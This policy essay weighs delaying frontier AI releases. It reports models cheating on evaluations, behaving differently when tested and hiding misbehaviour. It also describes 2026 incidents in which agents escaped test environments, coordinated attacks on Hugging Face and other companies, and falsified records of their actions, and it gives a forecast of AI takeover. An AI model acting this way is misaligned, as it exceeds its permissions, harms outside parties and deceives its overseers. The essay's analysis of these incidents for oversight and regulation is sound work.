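The government's nineteen-day shutdown of Fable 5 in June probably made preparation harder, because it also cut off cyber defenders in allied countries. Nineteen days is a noticeable part of a lead that may last only four months. A government that wants allies to use the delay well has to give their defenders early access, and could start with the hospitals and utilities that take longest to install updates.

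## The case for caution when a model's behaviour is poorly understood

Anthropic had a specific reason to withhold Mythos Preview in April 2026, because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The decision is harder when testers have found nothing alarming in a new model but do not understand it well either. The argument for waiting in that situation has four premises:

1. Developers cannot reliably predict or detect all of a new model's dangerous capabilities.
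2. Some of the harms would be severe.
3. Some releases are irreversible.
4. Delay yields useful knowledge about the model.

If all four are true, a developer should hold back the release until there is evidence that the model is safe.

Most of this argument goes back to three problems that Anderljung and colleagues described in 2023. The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that particular skills can appear suddenly as models grow, even though overall performance improves smoothly. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. But a general-purpose model can attempt so many tasks that nobody can test them all, and users keep finding new abilities after release. For example, users found that models solved harder problems when told to reason step by step.

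The "deployment safety problem" is that a developer cannot reliably prevent harm even from abilities it knows about. Users look for ways around the safeguards, and the same request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. The "proliferation problem" is that models spread rapidly. Because dangerous abilities can go unnoticed, a developer may not learn that it should have kept a model private until others have copies.

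Anderljung and colleagues want developers to assess a model before release and repeat a lighter assessment regularly, perhaps every three months. This only makes sense if more testing reveals more about the model, which is a fourth premise, separate from the paper's three problems.

### Caution without a ban

The argument for caution doesn't require a ban on releasing any model with uncertain effects, which would forbid every new model. Neither does the precautionary principle in European law. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), which applies the principle to the legal status of AI systems, gives three conditions for using it. There must be scientific uncertainty about a possible harm, the harm must be serious or irreversible, and doing nothing must carry more risk than proportionate prevention.

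Anderljung and colleagues suggest four responses, depending on what the risk assessment finds:

| Result of the assessment | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Severe harm is extremely unlikely, even if users later improve the model | Release it without special restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Restrict transfers of the weights to high-risk parties and monitor closely, perhaps for 12 months |
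| Some severe risks, but also some safe uses | Release it with strong safeguards, such as identity checks and limits on fine-tuning |
| Severe risks that the developer cannot confidently reduce | Do not release it; protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

A poorly understood model belongs in the second row, so its developer could still sell access to it. But the developer cannot keep the weights from high-risk parties after publishing them on the internet. In practice, the second row therefore means offering the model as a service and withholding the weights for a while.

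*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* similarly proposes that a model not yet shown to be safe should get the narrowest access allowed in its group, or move to a stricter group until the developer supplies the evidence.

No set of tests covers everything a model might do, so "evidence of safety" cannot mean proof. Nobody has agreed on how much evidence is enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved both how to define acceptable risk in terms of actual harms and how to make release decisions when many effects are hard to quantify. Without a standard, a demand for evidence can become a ban, because an official can always ask for one more test. A fair rule would name the tests and the deadline in advance.

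### What tests of GPT-5.6 Sol could measure

The premise about undetected capabilities is the easiest to check against recent evidence. In June, METR (2026), an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

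| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

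METR still judged, from other test results and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, and that it could not fully automate AI research. This is reasonable, but some of those results came from OpenAI. An argument from the trend is also weakest when a model suddenly departs from it, which is the case that matters most here.

Models can also detect when they are being tested, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave when customers use it. Anderljung and colleagues warned of this in 2023.

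METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly. OpenAI's monitoring had caught it cheating and concealing misbehaviour, so it would probably catch worse behaviour too. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. Outside testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether such a model was safer or better at avoiding detection, and they do not get that access in an ordinary pre-release evaluation.

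Tests can also exaggerate the danger. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) point out that a model that schemes in a test, by secretly pursuing goals its users do not share, may never do so in real use. They therefore look for incidents outside the laboratory.

Outside testing also has practical limits. OpenAI reviewed METR's findings before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page on METR's site, adds that METR may measure a model long after release, or not at all, because it lacks capacity.

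### The break-ins of July 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, rates the model's capabilities as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model began breaking out of an isolated test environment that same day. They then broke into Hugging Face, which later counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. They also obtained credentials for four other platforms. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

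OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigate at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that AI agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI published its own findings the same day, but Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything.

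Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected a few separate escapes. Instead, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack. The investigators found that most of the agents attacking Hugging Face were trying to learn how the automatic scorer would check their work. Early reports said that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, but the investigators found that the agents already had a way to get those answers.

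About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators studied contained false records of what an agent had done. These seemed to be small, fairly obvious trials, but Cotra could not rule out better-hidden ones. This is a serious problem for testers because transcripts are among their main evidence of how a model behaves.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Across six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three outside companies. In the most serious case, it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. The two companies Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not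 noticed the break-ins.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate does not apply to ordinary use, because the models ran without the outer safeguards that customers get. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, published in May, lists 44 incidents but cannot provide a rate. METR says it chose some because they were interesting and took others from companies' own publications.

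*What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, concludes that the risk is no longer hypothetical, though two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. A week later Meta reported that one of its models had hacked another company, according to a BBC report cited by Woodward and Rogoyski.

### Failed containment and unexplained behaviour

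Woodward and Rogoyski object to the claim that OpenAI's models "went rogue". They argue that people had reduced the safeguards, failed to isolate the test environment and told the models to find ways through a computer system, and that the models then followed those instructions without reliable limits. Anthropic similarly describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. It had told Claude that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

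Failed containment explains how the models reached real companies, and better isolation would probably have prevented the damage. But the containment failure does not fully explain what the models did once they had the opportunity. Cotra reports that, without being asked, OpenAI's agents often helped one another with no benefit to their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that could make them fail. METR wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

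The Claude models also behaved differently from one another:

| Model | What it did when there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued the attack |
| Mythos 5 | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation |
| Unreleased research model | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

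Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three unplanned incidents. Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that its next step would be unacceptable on the real internet, but took the step because it believed it was in a test. A model that behaves well only when it thinks the consequences are real can do harm if it mistakes a real situation for a test.

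Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Cotra thinks the attack was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. She expects that by about the end of February 2027, frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. This is her personal opinion, and it assumes a second, equally large jump will follow soon. The agents in July put much less effort into hiding from people than her scenario requires.

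The incidents therefore support a slightly different version of the first premise. OpenAI already knew that GPT-5.6 Sol was good at hacking, but it failed to predict how the model would use that capability.

The attacks are weaker evidence for delaying public releases, because they happened during the developers' own testing and a longer delay usually means more testing. A company that withholds a poorly understood model still has to contain it. Woodward and Rogoyski complain that regulators concentrate on the terms of public release and give too little attention to how models are run, which is where the July failure occurred.

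### What a delay is worth

Anthropic's experience shows that a delay yields knowledge only when somebody examines the records. The earliest of its three incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed it for three months. The company began its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day.

A calculation with invented numbers can show when it is worth delaying a model's release to test it properly. Suppose a new model has a 2 per cent chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cause 1,000 units of harm. If the flaw exists, two months of testing would have a 50 per cent chance of finding it, in which case the developer could prevent the harm. The model would provide 3 units of benefit in each month of use.

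The expected saving is the chance of a flaw, multiplied by the chance of finding it and by the harm:

0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10

The two lost months lose 2 × 3 = 6 units of benefit, so waiting is better by 4 units. But if there is also a 50 per cent chance that another developer releases an equal model with the same flaw and the harm happens anyway, waiting prevents only 5 units of expected harm, which is less than the 6 it loses. The two choices are equal when that chance is 40 per cent.

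Other assumptions matter just as much:

| Change to the original example | Expected saving | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | Wait |
| An equal model appears anyway with probability one half | 5 | 6 | Release |
| The developer can withdraw the model after 300 units of harm | 3 | 6 | Release |
| Vetted users have the model during testing, which halves the cost | 10 | 3 | Wait |
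| Vetted users have it, and an equal model appears with probability one half | 5 | 3 | Wait |

The third row shows why reversibility matters. A developer that can switch a closed model off might reasonably release it at once and monitor it closely, even though it should wait before publishing the same model's weights. The last two rows show that staged release makes waiting less harmful for the people with the most urgent need, assuming that no vetted user leaks the model or triggers the flaw.

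The calculation can also help a developer decide when to stop testing. Suppose each month of testing has about a 29 per cent chance of finding a flaw that is still hidden, or 50 per cent over two months. The first month saves 5.9 units, the second 4.1 and the third 2.9. Each month of delay loses 3 units, so the developer should release the model after the second month. If there is a 50 per cent chance that an equivalent model will appear anyway, even the first month saves only 2.9 units, so there is no reason to wait.

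The capability lag has been short for most kinds of ability, so there is often a substantial chance that another developer will release an equal model. That model will probably share a dangerous general ability, such as skill at hacking, but it may not share a flaw caused by an accident in one company's training. A competitor's release therefore does not make the harm from such a flaw inevitable.

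The largest weakness of the calculation is the assumed 2 per cent chance of a hidden flaw. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that frontier AI involves events to which nobody can assign probabilities, and others that nobody has imagined. If the true chance of a flaw could be anything from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the expected saving ranges from 0.5 to 50 units, and the calculation cannot settle whether to wait. It can still show how likely someone must think a hidden flaw is for waiting to be worthwhile. In the original example, the chance must be above 1.2 per cent, or above 2.4 per cent if an equal model has a one-half chance of appearing.

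The calculation also treats a 2 per cent chance of losing 1,000 units as no worse than a certain loss of 20. A government might reasonably accept a certain loss of more than 20 to avoid the risk of a disaster from which its country could not recover.

### Risks on both sides

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has long argued that a strict precautionary principle defeats itself, because precautions create risks of their own. If a model could help researchers find a treatment, patients suffer while the developer delays its release. Anderljung and colleagues add that regulation can slow AI safety research and so worsen the problem it is meant to solve.

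This is a good argument against any rule that counts only the harm from release. It is much weaker against a rule that also counts the benefits lost through delay, as the calculation does by subtracting 3 units for each lost month. Officials may still undercount those benefits, because a disaster is easier to imagine than a treatment that arrives late. Sunstein does not reject precaution altogether. According to *Dark Speculation*, he argued in 2023 that regulators have to take account of uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability.

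Caution can harm defenders, for example, by cutting off their access to a model, as happened to some in the June shutdown. Giving vetted defenders early access, including foreign ones, answers much of this objection. The loss may also be smaller than it appears. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as default passwords and software that nobody has updated. An organisation can fix those without a frontier model, but this doesn't help a team looking for unknown flaws in an operating system.

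### Resilience as an alternative

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should generally favour resilience over trying to keep AI out of the wrong hands. Like the adaptation Toner recommends, resilience protects people whichever model causes the harm, whereas delaying one company's release protects them only from that company's model.

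The usual reply is that governments can do both, as Anderljung and colleagues recommend. Governments can also learn from testing what they need to withstand. If two months of tests show that a model can attack a certain kind of hospital equipment, hospitals can disconnect that equipment before the model is released.

The two approaches conflict more when a restriction lasts for years, because officials may then rely on it and neglect the defences they will need when it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against long restrictions is stronger for hacking than for biological weapons, because people can build defences against hacking more quickly.

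### Concentration of power

A rule that requires evidence of safety gives power to whoever judges the evidence and favours companies that can afford the tests. Anderljung and colleagues support regulation, but they acknowledge that it can strengthen established companies and warn that regulators without enough expertise come to depend on the companies they oversee. Open weights, by contrast, reduce customers' dependence on a few providers.

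A government can reduce this problem but probably not remove it. It can apply the rule only to models that go beyond what is already available, so that a small company matching an older model is exempt. It can also pay for smaller developers' tests. Anderljung and colleagues suggest making officials wait before they work for companies they regulated, and giving many different groups a role in writing the rules.

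A newcomer trying to overtake the leaders would still be at a disadvantage, because it would have to wait while they went on selling their existing models. Losing two months of revenue might bankrupt a start-up but hardly affect OpenAI. This is a strong reason for short, fixed limits on how long an official may delay a release.

Doing nothing also leaves power with a few companies, which now mostly decide which outsiders may test their models, how much access they get and what they may publish. METR's agreement with OpenAI is an example. A legal right of access for independent testers would reduce the companies' power without restricting the release of any model.

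### Acting before the evidence is complete

Critics also say that governments would be regulating based on speculation. Much of the evidence for dangerous behaviour comes from artificial tests, the incident lists are not representative, and no AI model is known to have caused a catastrophe. Forecasts do not help much, because the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds too little evidence to rule out any of its scenarios for 2030, which range from a plateau in AI progress to continued acceleration.

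The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. As *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) summarises it, acting too early may entrench weak or badly aimed measures, but waiting for more complete evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The dilemma does not by itself favour either side. Critics can fairly object that rules tend to outlast the fears that produced them. But some harms become evident only after people have suffered them, and July's events show that companies can miss important evidence in their own records. The kind of rule a government chooses also matters greatly, because the dilemma is less severe for measures that produce evidence and are easy to repeal.

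### Reporting duties, conditional release and licences

Governments have three main ways to act on the argument for caution. They can require developers to report what they know, attach conditions to a release, or forbid release without a licence.

| Measure | Cost if the model is harmless | How easily a government can undo it | Effect if the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Staff time and some loss of secrecy | Easily | Warns officials, but stops nothing by itself |
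| Conditional release | Weeks or months of lost or limited use | Fairly easily, if the conditions expire on a fixed date | Keeps the weights private or limits who can use the model while tests continue |
| Licensing | Longer delays, higher costs and fewer new competitors | With difficulty, once an agency and the licence holders depend on it | Can stop a release, or even training |

Reporting duties are the easiest to justify under uncertainty, because they cost little and provide the evidence that critics say is missing. They work best if they include near misses. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, and investigators use the reports to find common causes before more people are hurt. Under such a rule, a developer would have to report a break-in by its AI agents even if nobody was injured, which California's law may not have required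 in July.

Reports should also cover models that a company uses only internally. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) finds that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is a much more promising way to address the risks of misaligned models than assessing each model when it goes on sale. Several of the models involved in the July incidents were already in use inside their companies before any customer had access to them.

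Conditional release has greater drawbacks, so there is a good case for limiting it to irreversible decisions. The obvious candidate is publishing the weights of a model that is more capable than the best open-weight one. The developer could be required to wait for a fixed period after it starts selling access, and could then publish unless agreed tests had revealed a severe risk. The 12 months of monitoring that Anderljung and colleagues give as an example would be too long for many models, because an equally capable one would probably appear first. Two or three months would lose less of the benefit of publishing and still leave time for serious testing.

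Licensing is the strongest measure and the hardest to correct. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve it for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of a sufficient chance of large-scale harm and other measures seem inadequate. In 2023 they thought licensing the models of the time could be too burdensome. The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for licensing, particularly for hacking, but the harm so far has been limited and governments have not yet tried thorough reporting.

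A licence could apply to release, as it does for new medicines, or to development. Only a development licence would have covered the unreleased models in the July incidents. The United States has precedents for this. The builder of an experimental aircraft needs special certification before test flights, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. An AI regulator could similarly require secure test environments before a developer starts training. But it would need enough experts of its own to judge whether an environment was secure, since Anthropic and its testing partner both mistakenly believed that theirs had no internet connection.
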